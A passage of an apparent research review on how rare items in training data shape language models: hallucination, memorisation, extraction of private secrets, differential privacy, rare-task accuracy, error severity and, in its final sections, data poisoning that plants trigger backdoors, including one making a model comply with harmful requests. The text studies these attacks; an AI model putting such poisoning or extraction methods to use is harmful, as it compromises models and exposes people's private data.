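Unseen statements include new truths as well as falsehoods. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) points out that Kalai and Vempala's assumptions leave almost no room for discovery, because they make every unseen statement equally unlikely to be true. In science, existing data make some untested ideas much more plausible than others. The paper therefore adds a "frontier" of candidate statements that each have a reasonable chance of being true. A model that draws on this frontier produces, on average, one hallucination per discovery if each candidate has a 1/2 chance of being true,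 and nine if the chance is 1/10.

They tested this by fine-tuning two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B, on datasets with singleton rates from 0% to 100%. In one task, the model received a set of chemical elements, some target properties and a partial description of a crystal, and had to name the exact material. The test materials were added to a public database after the training data were collected. In the other task, the model had to find a single edit to a DNA sequence that would produce a given pattern of gene regulation. Higher singleton rates led to more correct answers for both models on both tasks. They also led to more hallucinations when gpt-oss-20b was tested on unseen materials from the same period as its training data.

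The benefit disappeared when they trained on the same materials data for three or five passes instead of one. Calibration error then grew with the singleton rate, which should weaken the effect according to the theory. The benefit did remain when they kept the number of different element combinations fixed, so it did not come from variety alone.

The singletons in the materials task differ slightly from those in the theory. Each was a combination of elements, such as iron and oxygen, that appeared in only one training example. The experiment therefore shows that examples of rarely covered combinations help a model generalise. It is weaker evidence that a count of single facts determines how much a model can discover.

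### How one rare token can derail a long answer

Rare items cause a different problem in long outputs. A model predicts each token from the text before it, including text it generated, so one odd token can affect everything that follows. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compared a model's average loss on text it generates, called its entropy, with its loss on human text. The two should be equal if the model is calibrated. In pretrained models with up to 72 billion parameters, loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly over the course of a passage, but entropy kept rising as the models generated more text.

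Cao and colleagues explain this with a simple model that counts the tokens in a training sample and writes by drawing from them. If it draws a token that it saw only once, it has too little data to continue sensibly, and the rest of its text becomes disordered. The chance of drawing such a token at each step is the singleton rate. If token frequencies follow a power law with an exponent α above 1, the singleton rate for a large sample of m tokens falls in proportion to m^(1/α − 1), as the missing mass does in Dębowski's argument.

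The exponent was about 1.5 in a collection of computer code and 1.11 in a collection of stories. Ten times more data would therefore cut the chance of derailment by about 54% for code but only 21% for stories. Cutting that chance to a tenth would take about 1,000 times more data for code and roughly 10 billion times more for stories.

Real models followed a similar pattern. In the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, the gap between entropy and loss shrank in proportion to model size raised to the power −0.35 for code and about −0.13 for stories and Wikipedia articles. The simple model predicts −0.33 for code and −0.10 for stories. It does not properly cover the Wikipedia articles, whose measured exponent was 0.92.

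This agreement is suggestive, but it comes from only three collections, and Cao and colleagues did not trace individual derailments to rare tokens. A large model's training data also contains nearly every token in its vocabulary many times. The explanation therefore works only if the singletons are something rarer than tokens, such as unusual ideas or combinations of words, and if these have a similarly heavy tail.

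Chat systems still produce long, coherent answers, partly because they discard unlikely tokens and partly because of post-training. Cao and colleagues found that lowering the sampling temperature, which favours likely tokens, reduced entropy but made models worse at predicting human text. Fine-tuning models to follow instructions had the same effects, and some of the largest models ended up with less entropy than they should have. Cao and colleagues prove that a model could avoid this trade-off if it could predict how uncertain the rest of the text would become after each possible next token. Their procedure for doing so is too slow to use in practice.

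## When do models memorise text they have seen only a few times?

The singleton bound holds even for a model that has memorised every fact it saw once, so it doesn't show whether models do memorise such facts or what they would gain by it. Neural networks often fit 95–100% of their training examples, including mislabelled ones, while getting only 50–80% of new examples right. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) argues that a learner has to memorise in this way to be as accurate as possible when data are heavy-tailed.

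### Why memorising a single example can pay

Feldman considers classification, in which a learner labels each input, for example as "bird" or "plane". He divides the data into subpopulations, groups of similar examples such as photographs of one species in flight. He assumes that for many subpopulations, the learner cannot predict the label until it has seen an example from that subpopulation.

Suppose a training set of n examples contains only one from some subpopulation. If the subpopulation's true frequency is about 1/n, similar examples will come up again, and memorising that example's label will help with all of them. If the subpopulation is far rarer, memorising the label gains almost nothing. The learner has one example in either case, so it cannot determine whether memorising the label will be useful.

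A small case, based on one of Feldman's, shows what is at stake. Half of the data comes from 500 uncommon subpopulations, each with a frequency of 1 in 1,000. The other half comes from 500,000 very rare ones, each with a frequency of 1 in a million. Every subpopulation has the label "yes" or "no", with no pattern to predict which. A sample of 1,000 examples will then contain roughly these singletons:

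| Subpopulations | Singletons in the sample | Their share of future data | Accuracy gained by memorising them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncommon | 184 | 18.4% | 9.2 points |
| Very rare | 500 | 0.05% | 0.025 points |

The gain is half of the share because a guess would be right half the time. A learner that knew the frequencies could ignore the 500 very rare singletons and memorise only the other 184. Without knowing the frequencies, it has to memorise all 684 to get the full benefit of those 184.

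In general, Feldman proves that on average

error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (number of singletons the model gets wrong)

where τ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has exactly one example in the sample. In the small case τ is 0.00027, and a learner that guesses gets about 342 singletons wrong, which again gives 9.2 points. For 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations that follow Zipf's law, singletons make up 17% of the sample and τ is 0.47/n. With ten equally common labels, a learner that only guesses on singletons has an error rate about 7 points above the lowest possible, which is 15%.

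Memorising singletons noticeably improves accuracy on new data only if some subpopulations have frequencies near 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. A dataset can contain many singletons without meeting this condition. Zipf's law spreads probability evenly over common, uncommon and rare items, so datasets of very different sizes will all have some subpopulations with frequencies near 1/n.

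The argument also holds when some labels are wrong. The learner should memorise a singleton's label if that label is more likely to be right than any other, even though it will memorise some wrong labels this way. When a mislabelled example has many correctly labelled neighbours, the learner can infer the right label from them and has no reason to memorise the wrong one.

Feldman defines the memorisation of an example as

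P(model gives the recorded label after training on all the data) − P(it does so after training on all the data except that example)

He suggests counting a label as memorised if the difference is above some fixed value, such as 0.5. The average difference over the training set is almost exactly the gap between accuracy on training examples and accuracy on new ones. If a model gets 98% of its training examples right and 70% of new ones, its average memorisation is about 28%.

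### Does memorising one example help with others?

The theory requires that learning one example improves predictions on similar ones. Feldman reports that he and Chiyuan Zhang later tested this on image datasets. They found that the memorised examples were a mix of mislabelled images and valid but unusual ones, and that removing them from the training data significantly lowered accuracy. They also found pairs of similar, atypical images, one in the training set and one in the test set, where removing the training image sharply lowered the model's accuracy on the test image.

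Evidence from language tasks is less direct. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on invented job applications to produce a number for each applicant. An unstated rule determined each number from six details in the application. The models learned the rule when it was easy and stored almost none of the numbers, but when the rule was too hard to find, they associated each number with the applicant's name. This supports Feldman's premise that models memorise what they cannot infer. However, memorising one applicant's number does not help predict another's, so the experiment could not show a benefit from memorisation.

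Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted questions and answers from standard tests into pretraining text. On three of the tests, a single copy raised a model's accuracy on the inserted questions. Accuracy on other questions from the same tests mostly did not improve, and it fell on WinoGrande, where the model has to work out which noun a sentence refers to. The models did especially badly on sentences that were nearly identical to a memorised one but had a different answer. Memorising an example lowered accuracy on these close neighbours because Feldman's assumption that similar examples share a label did not hold.

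Memorised pieces may also help in new combinations. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, prove this for a linear model, which adds up a contribution from each feature of the input. Similarly, someone who knows the prices of bread and milk can work out the price of saffron from the total on one receipt for all three. If another receipt reveals the price of truffles, they can work out the total for saffron and truffles without having seen the two together.

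This fails if a receipt has two unknown items, so the proof requires that few examples contain more than one rare feature. For a power law, the exponent must be above 1, or above 2 if the training labels are noisy. Word frequencies have an exponent close to 1, and errors in the simulations were larger at that value.

Zhou and colleagues also trained small image networks to add up the labels of three pictures. Ten of the pictures were unusual handwritten characters that appeared only once in training. The test combined two of them at a time, which training never did. A network that processed each picture separately had a test loss of 0.18 when it memorised its training data and 2.87 when strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, prevented memorisation. A network that mixed the pictures from the first layer on had a loss of about 23 in both cases, so memorising helped only when the network's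 design let it combine what it had memorised. The test reused the same ten pictures, so it shows that networks can recombine memorised items, but not that they can recognise new versions of them.

### Copies, corpus size and timing

To find out how many times a language model must see a text to memorise it, Wei and colleagues pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. For each combination of model and corpus size, they trained one model on the ordinary text and another on the same text with insertions, including book passages, biographies, chats and test questions. They randomly assigned each of these texts to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Comparing the inserted texts with similar ones they had left out let them separate the effect of insertion from how easy a text was to predict.

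The 8-billion-parameter model memorised less on nearly all tasks when the same number of copies appeared in 500 billion tokens rather than 100 billion. Wei and colleagues call this dilution. In the larger corpus, a text with 16 copies is five times rarer and its copies are further apart on average. The experiment changes both at once, so it cannot show which matters more. The number of copies alone does not determine the risk, just as the number of mentions alone does not determine whether a model learns a fact. Larger models also memorised texts from fewer copies.

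Timing made a large difference. Wei and colleagues trained further 1-billion-parameter models with all the insertions in one part of the run. When the insertions came only in the first quarter, the final model had not memorised the inserted texts. Earlier checkpoints had memorised them, so the model forgot the texts after they stopped appearing, much as narrow networks forget rare tasks. When the insertions came only in the last quarter, the model memorised more than when they were spread throughout. Wei and colleagues suggest putting sensitive data early in training and diluting it in a larger corpus. Neither measure separates private details from useful rare facts, so both could also weaken knowledge that developers want the model to keep.

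Forgetting also appeared when Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, pretrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens that included test questions and their answers. By the end of training, four copies of a question and its answer had raised accuracy on such questions by about one percentage point, and 144 copies had raised it by 19 points.

A model can leak personal information even if the copies in its training data are worded differently. Wei and colleagues trained some models on reworded versions of each invented biography. An attacker who knew only a person's name could recover more details from an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way than from one trained on exact copies, at least when there were many copies. Removing exact duplicates from a corpus would leave these reworded versions in place.

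### When can someone extract a secret?

Fine-tuning data often contain private records, and some details recur across them. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) measured how many times an email address or phone number had to appear before a model would reveal it. They fine-tuned four models with about 1 to 2 billion parameters on 75,000 ordinary examples plus 800 of these secrets, each appearing 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times. They then gave each model the text that came before a secret and checked whether the model correctly produced the secret.

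Llama 3.2 1B revealed 16% of secrets at five copies, 64% at ten and 95% at twenty. Gemma 3 1B revealed almost none at ten copies, 8% at twenty and 62% at fifty. A number of copies that is safe for one model can therefore be dangerous for another of about the same size.

Different secrets had different numbers of copies, so some of the increase could have come from the secrets themselves. Noor and colleagues checked this by training Gemma 2 2B repeatedly with the same 50 secrets:

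| Copies of each secret | Share the model revealed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 36% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 20 | 95% |
| 50 | 98% |

Feldman predicts that models memorise outliers, and extraction studies find that they reproduce duplicates. Both can be true because they concern different quantities. Feldman's definition measures influence, or how much the model's prediction depends on having a particular example in the data. Extraction requires the model to give the whole text a high enough probability to produce it.

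Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model trained without someone's four-digit code gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000. One copy in the training data raises this to 1 in 100, and twenty copies raise it to 90%. The single copy has a large influence, because it makes the code 100 times more likely, but the model will still usually give a wrong code. An outlier can therefore affect a model strongly without being easy to extract. With twenty copies, the model will usually give the right code, but removing one copy might lower the probability only to 89%, so duplicated text can be easy to extract even when each copy has little influence.

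Wei and colleagues found the same gap. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage were enough to lower the loss significantly, but the model reproduced passages word for word more often only when there were at least 16 copies. In Bordt and Pawelczyk's tests with artificial strings, those made of rare tokens were the easiest to memorise, and going from one copy to 16 doubled the measured privacy risk.

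Noor and colleagues tested whether measures of influence could predict which secrets a model would reveal. Using the model's loss, they identified the revealed secret in 69% of pairs containing one revealed and one unrevealed secret, where chance is 50%. With a strong membership inference attack, which tests whether an example was in the training data, they identified the revealed secret only 54% of the time. Under other training settings, the same attack could distinguish training examples from unseen ones more than 96% of the time for several models.

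Extraction is imperfect evidence too, because a model can correctly complete a sequence that never appeared word for word in its training data. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that their model did this for 74.4% of one set of such sequences.

### Rare secrets in a larger dataset

During fine-tuning, a model usually goes through the data several times, so it sees even a record with only one copy repeatedly. Developers typically end training when the validation loss, the average loss on examples kept out of training, stops falling. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that this rule gives rare records the least protection against memorisation.

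Researchers fine-tuned models with 70 million and 160 million parameters on 2,000 examples. In most examples, the task was to give contact details stated in a job application. In the other 1% to 10%, the task was to give the applicant's favourite number, a random four-digit number that was not in the application, so the models could get it right only by memorising it. To measure memorisation, the researchers compared the probability each model gave a favourite number with the probability from a reference model trained in the same way on other data.

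The smaller the share of secrets in the training mixture, the more strongly the models memorised each one. When secrets made up 1% of the mixture, or 20 secrets, the models memorised them far more strongly than models trained on the same number of secrets alone. At 5% to 10%, mixing in ordinary examples made little difference. When models trained on secrets alone, validation loss was lowest after one pass, because there was nothing general to learn. Adding ordinary examples kept validation loss falling for several more passes, and the models saw the secrets again in each one.

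In the pretraining experiments described earlier, frequent examples crowded out rare ones. The opposite happened here, probably because the dataset is small. A model with 70 million parameters can easily store 20 four-digit numbers, and it sees them again on each pass before it can forget them.

Real documents can have the same structure, such as an ordinary text that contains an unpredictable phone number. When Ustaomeroglu and colleagues fine-tuned models on student essays, memorisation of personal details rose throughout training, even while the validation loss was falling. A falling validation loss is therefore no evidence that a model has not memorised individual records. Lower learning rates and larger datasets reduced memorisation but did not eliminate it.

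### The cost of differential privacy

Differential privacy puts a formal limit on how much any one training example can influence a model. For any two datasets that differ in one example, and any set of possible outcomes, it requires

P(outcome with the first dataset) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome with the second dataset) + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger privacy. The usual method, DP-SGD, clips each example's gradient to a fixed maximum length, then adds random noise to each update.

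Suppose a model trained without a certain phone number would produce it once in ten million attempts. Under differentially private training with ε = 5 and δ = 0.00001, adding one copy to the training data can raise this to at most about once in 40,000. The guarantee weakens rapidly with repetition, because k copies multiply ε by k. With four copies, the limit is above 100%, so it no longer restricts how often the model could produce the number.

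The limit applies equally to useful singletons. With ten labels, ε = 0.69 and a negligible δ, a model can predict a singleton's correct label at most 20% of the time if the other examples give no clue to it. The limit affects labels supported by many examples much less. Feldman considers two groups with equally varied data, one contributing 50,000 examples and the other 10,000. In his calculation, limiting memorisation to 0.5 lowers accuracy by 1.5 percentage points for the larger group and 3.5 for the smaller.

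Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, analyse DP-SGD in a two-layer network and conclude that its clipping and noise suppress the memorisation that unusual examples depend on. Their theory compares upper limits on the error, so it doesn't prove that the actual error is larger for unusual examples. Their experiments with two image datasets support the conclusion more directly. After ordinary training, accuracy was nearly the same for typical and unusual images, but after training with DP-SGD it was significantly lower for unusual ones.

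Noor and colleagues measured the protection and the overall cost in language models. This table gives the smallest tested number of copies at which a model revealed at least half of the secrets, and its accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another:

| Model | Copies, ordinary training | Copies, clipping without noise | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
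| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 | 50 | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 20 | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50 | 50 | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma 1B | over 50 | over 50 | 54.1% | 32.4% |

With DP-SGD at ε = 5, no model revealed any secret, even at 50 copies. The formal guarantee for single examples does not explain this result because it is too weak to be meaningful at that level of repetition, and stronger attacks might still succeed. DP-SGD also severely reduced accuracy, and VaultGemma did no better than guessing among MNLI's three possible answers. Clipping alone preserved accuracy but did not reliably protect secrets. At 50 copies, it raised the share of secrets that Gemma 3 revealed from 62% to 83%. Noor and colleagues did not report accuracy separately for common and rare inputs, so the evidence that differential privacy reduces accuracy most on rare inputs still comes mainly from theory and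 image classifiers.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues propose a more selective method, which penalises a model whenever it gives a token more probability than the reference model does. In the mixture with 20 secrets, this brought memorisation close to the level of an untrained model and raised the average loss by only a few thousandths. DP-SGD came close to that level only at settings that increased the loss several-fold. The new method has no formal guarantee, and nobody has tested it against an attacker who adapts to it. It may also suppress useful rare examples, because the reference model has not seen those either, and this damage would barely affect the average loss.

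## How well do models handle inputs and situations that are rare in their training data?

A model can sometimes handle something it didn't learn in training if the prompt contains the information it needs. For example, if a user explains a few invented words, the model can translate a sentence that uses them. This is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's weights. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) report in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that skewed training data can encourage in-context learning.

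### Learning from the prompt

Chan and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences of handwritten characters. Each sequence had eight images, each followed by its numerical label, and then a final image whose label the network had to predict. A character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could store labels in its weights. In many sequences, three of the eight earlier images showed the same character as the final one, so the network could copy the label from them instead.

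They then tested the two abilities separately. To test in-context learning, they showed the network four labelled examples of each of two characters that were absent from training, then asked it to label another example. To test storage in the weights, they asked it to label characters from training whose labels were not in the sequence.

When all characters were equally common, the networks could not both learn from context and store characters. More kinds of character, or more sequences with repeats, improved in-context learning but weakened storage. Chan and colleagues then gave 12,800 kinds of character a Zipf distribution and varied its exponent. With an exponent of 0, which makes all characters equally common, the networks learned only from context. With a high exponent, they stored the most common characters but lost in-context learning. With an exponent near 1, they did both well.

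The way the data is spread across characters may explain this. At an exponent of 1, the ten most common characters make up about 29% of the data, which is enough repetition for the model to store their labels. The other 12,790 make up 71%, so copying from context is still useful. At an exponent of 3, the three most common characters make up 97% of the data, so the model gains little from learning anything else.

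The networks never stored the labels of the rare characters. At every exponent, they labelled these characters no better than chance unless the sequence supplied the label. The best exponent may differ in other settings, and its match with the exponent for word frequencies could be a coincidence. Skewed data alone was not enough to make a network learn from context, since older recurrent networks trained on similar sequences never did.

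Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, derive a similar effect mathematically. They analyse a two-layer transformer that can predict the next token in two ways. It can store a fixed pairing, such as "Turing" after "Alan", or it can find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. The network learns the stored pairings first. Examples that it can already predict from them then produce almost no gradient, so they stop helping it learn to copy. The gradient for copying shrinks to a fraction

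r + (1 − r) × v

of its original size, where r is the share of rare tokens and v is how often a common token is followed by something other than its usual partner. If v is 10%, raising r from 5% to 40% raises this fraction from about 15% to 46%, so the network learns to copy faster.

Rare words also tend to come in bursts. Most documents never mention a harpsichord, but one that does will probably mention it several times. Musat and colleagues prove that the gradient for copying grows in proportion to the number of repeats, provided the repeats make up a small part of the context. Each repeat supports the same prediction, while unrelated text gives no consistent signal.

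The theory simplifies the tail by assuming that no rare token recurs in another sequence. The order of learning may also vary, because some of Chan and colleagues' networks relied on context early in training and later switched to stored labels. Still, both studies suggest that training on rare items can give a model a general way of handling new ones, even if it memorizes none of the rare items.

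### Familiar skills in unusual forms

A task can be hard for a model because the task or its answer is unusual, even when the prompt contains everything the task requires. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Embers of Autoregression* with tasks that have one correct answer and a simple procedure for finding it. One task was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. People often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers online, so it is about 60 times more common in web text than a shift of 2. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were much more accurate with a shift of 13, although the decoding procedure is equally simple for both shifts.

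GPT-4 was also more accurate when the correct answer was a likely piece of text. When decoding messages in which each letter had been shifted 13 places in the alphabet, it got 51% right if the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% if it was an improbable string of words. When reversing the order of a list of words, it got 97% right for likely outputs and 53% for unlikely ones. In one counting example, it correctly counted 30 letters but also answered "30" when there were 29, a number that is much less common in text.

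McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | answer) × P(answer)

A model decoding a cipher can favour a common wrong sentence over a rare correct one because it estimates imperfectly how well each fits the letters. Only one answer fits the prompt, so how common it is would make no difference if the estimates were perfect. But if the model estimates that the letters fit the right sentence 20 times better than a wrong one, and the wrong sentence is 1,000 times more common in text, the model will favour the wrong sentence by 50 to 1.

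These results are now mainly of historical interest, because reasoning models can work through such a task step by step before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the same group tested o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and found that it had nearly closed the gap between common and rare tasks. For example, o1 scored 100% when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when using the second letters. The gap reappeared on harder versions, such as sorting words that all begin with "i" into reverse alphabetical order. Accuracy also still depended on how probable the answer was, ranging on ciphers from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

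o1 sometimes used far more tokens on the rare version of a task, even when it was equally accurate on the common version. Measuring only accuracy can therefore miss the extra difficulty, which could matter when a system limits how long a model may reason.

More recent tests also show that reasoning usually helps with counting. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted letters correctly 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% with extensive reasoning. The two Claude models among them made no errors either way. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports that reasoning raised counting capacity by 64% and 113% in two models and made no difference in two others. It lowered capacity by 40% in a fifth model, which kept recounting until it ran out of tokens. These are tests of counting in general, so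 they don't establish how much the rarity of an answer still matters in current models.

### Consistency on easy questions

Current models make few errors on simple questions, but a user may need the right answer every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliably models answer 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, which require the same skill but differ in their details. Eighteen models answered each question six times, and the researchers used the results to calculate how often a model would be right on a single try and how often it would be right on all 16 tries at a family, four for each question.

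| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, and on average they got 86% of questions right on all 16 tries. If errors were equally likely on every try, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The actual scores are higher because each model often gets a few questions wrong but gets most others right every time. Different models also tend to fail on the same questions. In one family of four questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question, which accounted for 78 errors, compared with 11 for the other three combined.

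Most of the errors seem to come from perception, although rarity could also produce this pattern if the difficult questions were unlike anything in the training data. An automated judge attributed 73% of wrong answers to misreading an image, for example by misjudging an object's position or miscounting objects. In only 8% of wrong answers did a model answer a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, such as the original form of a well-known riddle in which the researchers had changed a key detail. These errors resemble overshadowing, where a common pattern displaces a rare one. A second judge agreed with the first on the cause in 84% of cases.

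The effect of reasoning also suggests that perception is the problem. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its score on all 16 tries rose by 42 percentage points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but only 3 on visual ones. Kelly and colleagues did not count how often similar images or questions appear in training data, so unusual visual arrangements may still contribute to the perception errors.

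The scores don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered wrongly. The scores also don't show that people are more reliable, because the researchers didn't test whether people would be right every time. People working without tools correctly answered 91% of the original questions, one from each family.

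### Misjudging how probable rare text is

A model can assign the wrong probabilities to rare text even when there is no single right answer. This is hard to measure because nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, avoided this problem by using a language model as an artificial language. They trained it on 1.5 million English sentences and could then calculate the exact probability of any sentence it generated. They trained other models on a million of these generated sentences and compared the models' probabilities with the true ones.

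The models assigned too little probability to new sentences, and the error grew as the sentences became rarer. The missing probability went to malformed text rather than to common sentences. The researchers produced this text by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the error, but the improvement eventually levelled off.

This experiment used models that are small by current standards, and its artificial language may be simpler than English. However, the result fits Cao and colleagues' finding that text from pretrained models becomes more disordered as it gets longer. Sampling methods that discard unlikely tokens remove much of the malformed text, but they also remove some valid text that the models already made too improbable.

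Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, took strings of tokens from the training data of the Pythia models, counted which token came next each time, and compared these frequencies with the models' predictions. The match was almost perfect for about 20% of the strings in a sample chosen to cover different lengths and frequencies. Agreement generally improved with model size and training, but many strings still had large mismatches.

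A mismatch between a model's probabilities and the frequencies in its training data is not always a mistake. If a string appears only once, the token that follows it has a frequency of 100%, and a model that gave that token a probability of 100% would be memorising. But some mismatches involved frequent strings with many possible continuations, where sampling noise is a weaker explanation. For the larger models tested, the probabilities from separate training runs were also closer to each other than to the frequencies in the data, so random variation in training can't explain the whole difference.

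Models may devote some of their neurons mainly to rare words. In *Emergent Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) took neurons in the last feed-forward layer of Pythia models and fixed them, one at a time, at their average activity. About 1.7% of the neurons had an unusually large effect on predictions of rare words. But the main measurements covered only rare words, so the same neurons might matter just as much for common ones.

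### How severe are the errors?

A model's error rate does not measure how severe its errors are. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) asked 21 open models 10,000 factual questions and scored each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (a confident fabrication) in steps of 0.5. Seventeen of the models had heavy-tailed severity distributions, which Wang defines as those in which the number of errors falls more slowly than an exponential curve as severity rises. These distributions are not heavy-tailed in the strict mathematical sense, because the scale has a maximum.

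Wang borrows a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes:

log₁₀ N = a − b × m

where N is the number of errors with a severity of at least m, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. A smaller b means a heavier tail. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both erred on 58.6% of the questions, but their values of b were 0.655 and 1.122. Each additional point of severity therefore cuts the number of errors by a factor of about 4.5 for the first model and 13 for the second.

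Fitting b requires choosing a severity cutoff and ignoring errors below it. Wang's method sets a separate cutoff for each model. With those cutoffs, among models that use all their parameters for every token, model size had a rank correlation with b of −0.56 using automated scores and −0.86 using human scores, so larger models appeared to have heavier tails. With a cutoff of 0.5 for every model, the correlation using automated scores became +0.79, so larger models appeared to have lighter tails.

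An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose two models each make 1,000 errors:

| Model | Minor | Serious | Fabricated | Serious or fabricated, as a share of all errors | Fabricated, as a share of serious or fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 600 | 360 | 40 | 40% | 10% |
| Larger | 800 | 160 | 40 | 20% | 20% |

The larger model has the lighter tail if the tail starts at minor errors and the heavier tail if it starts at serious errors, even though both models fabricate equally often. A company choosing between them needs to know the number of fabrications per question, which the slope of the tail does not provide. Wang interprets the results as showing that larger models make fewer small slips but that a relatively higher fraction of their errors are catastrophic fabrications. However, a lighter tail with the cutoff at 0.5 means that small errors make up a larger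 share of all errors, as they do for the larger model in the example.

The choice of cutoffs may have created part of the negative correlation. With automated scores, the method set the cutoff at 3.0 for five of the six models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, but for only one of the 15 larger models. A higher cutoff leaves less of the scale above it, which tends to raise b and make the tail look lighter. When Wang adjusted for the models' error rates, the correlation also shrank to −0.20, which is not statistically significant. Showing that larger models fail more catastrophically would therefore require a common cutoff and a count of severe errors.

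The results also don't link severe errors to rare training data, because Wang did not measure how often the training text stated the facts in the questions. Three people classified a sample of the errors and found that the causes varied with severity. Failures to recall a fact made up 71% of the mildest errors but 14% of the most severe, where fabrication was the most common cause at 39%.

Wang also tested whether errors on easy questions could predict the number of severe errors on hard ones. The predicted and actual counts had a rank correlation of 0.44, below the target of 0.75 that Wang had set in advance. For 17 of the 21 models, the prediction was too low by a factor of more than 1.5, because harder questions increased the number of errors at every level of severity.

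## How can a few harmful documents in a huge corpus change a model's behaviour?

Models seem to learn a fact only if it makes up a large enough share of the training data, and they memorise a passage less when the same number of copies appears in a larger corpus. Behaviours that researchers plant on purpose seem to depend instead on the number of documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 documents could plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes, regardless of how much ordinary text was in the training data.

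Data poisoning means adding documents to training data to change how a model behaves. Anyone can post text on the web pages that developers collect, so it matters whether an attack needs a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of documents. If it needed 0.1% of the data, an attacker would have to add a billion tokens to poison a trillion-token corpus, whereas the 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens.

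### The same number at every size

Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each corpus, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They ran each combination three times, training 72 models in total.

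To test the backdoor, the researchers had each model continue ordinary passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it is high for text that is hard to predict. An increase of 50 with the trigger meant noticeably worse text. With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 for every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, but this more than twentyfold drop in share did not weaken the backdoor.

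Souly and colleagues varied the share of poisoned examples more widely by resuming the training of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. The planted behaviour was switching from English to German after a trigger. At shares from 0.1% to 5%, success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. But when each batch contained more of them, the model needed more in total to learn the behaviour. The number of separate updates that include poisoned examples may therefore also matter, which would fit Huang and colleagues' finding that models learn a rare task less well when its examples are grouped together.

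Fine-tuning gave similar results. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to learn the language switch, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Llama 3.1 8B learned to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and again the amount of clean data made little difference. The formulas that Souly and colleagues fitted to these two sets of results imply that a dataset 100 times larger requires only three to five more poisoned examples for the same success rate. However, the number of poisoned examples needed can vary with the learning rate. In one set of runs, it fell from 90 to 20 when they raised the rate sixteenfold.

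### What survives post-training

The gibberish models had no post-training, so these results do not show whether the backdoor would reach users of a finished chat system. Zhang, Rando and colleagues had already tested this question with more poisoned data in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). They pretrained models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models on example answers and applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

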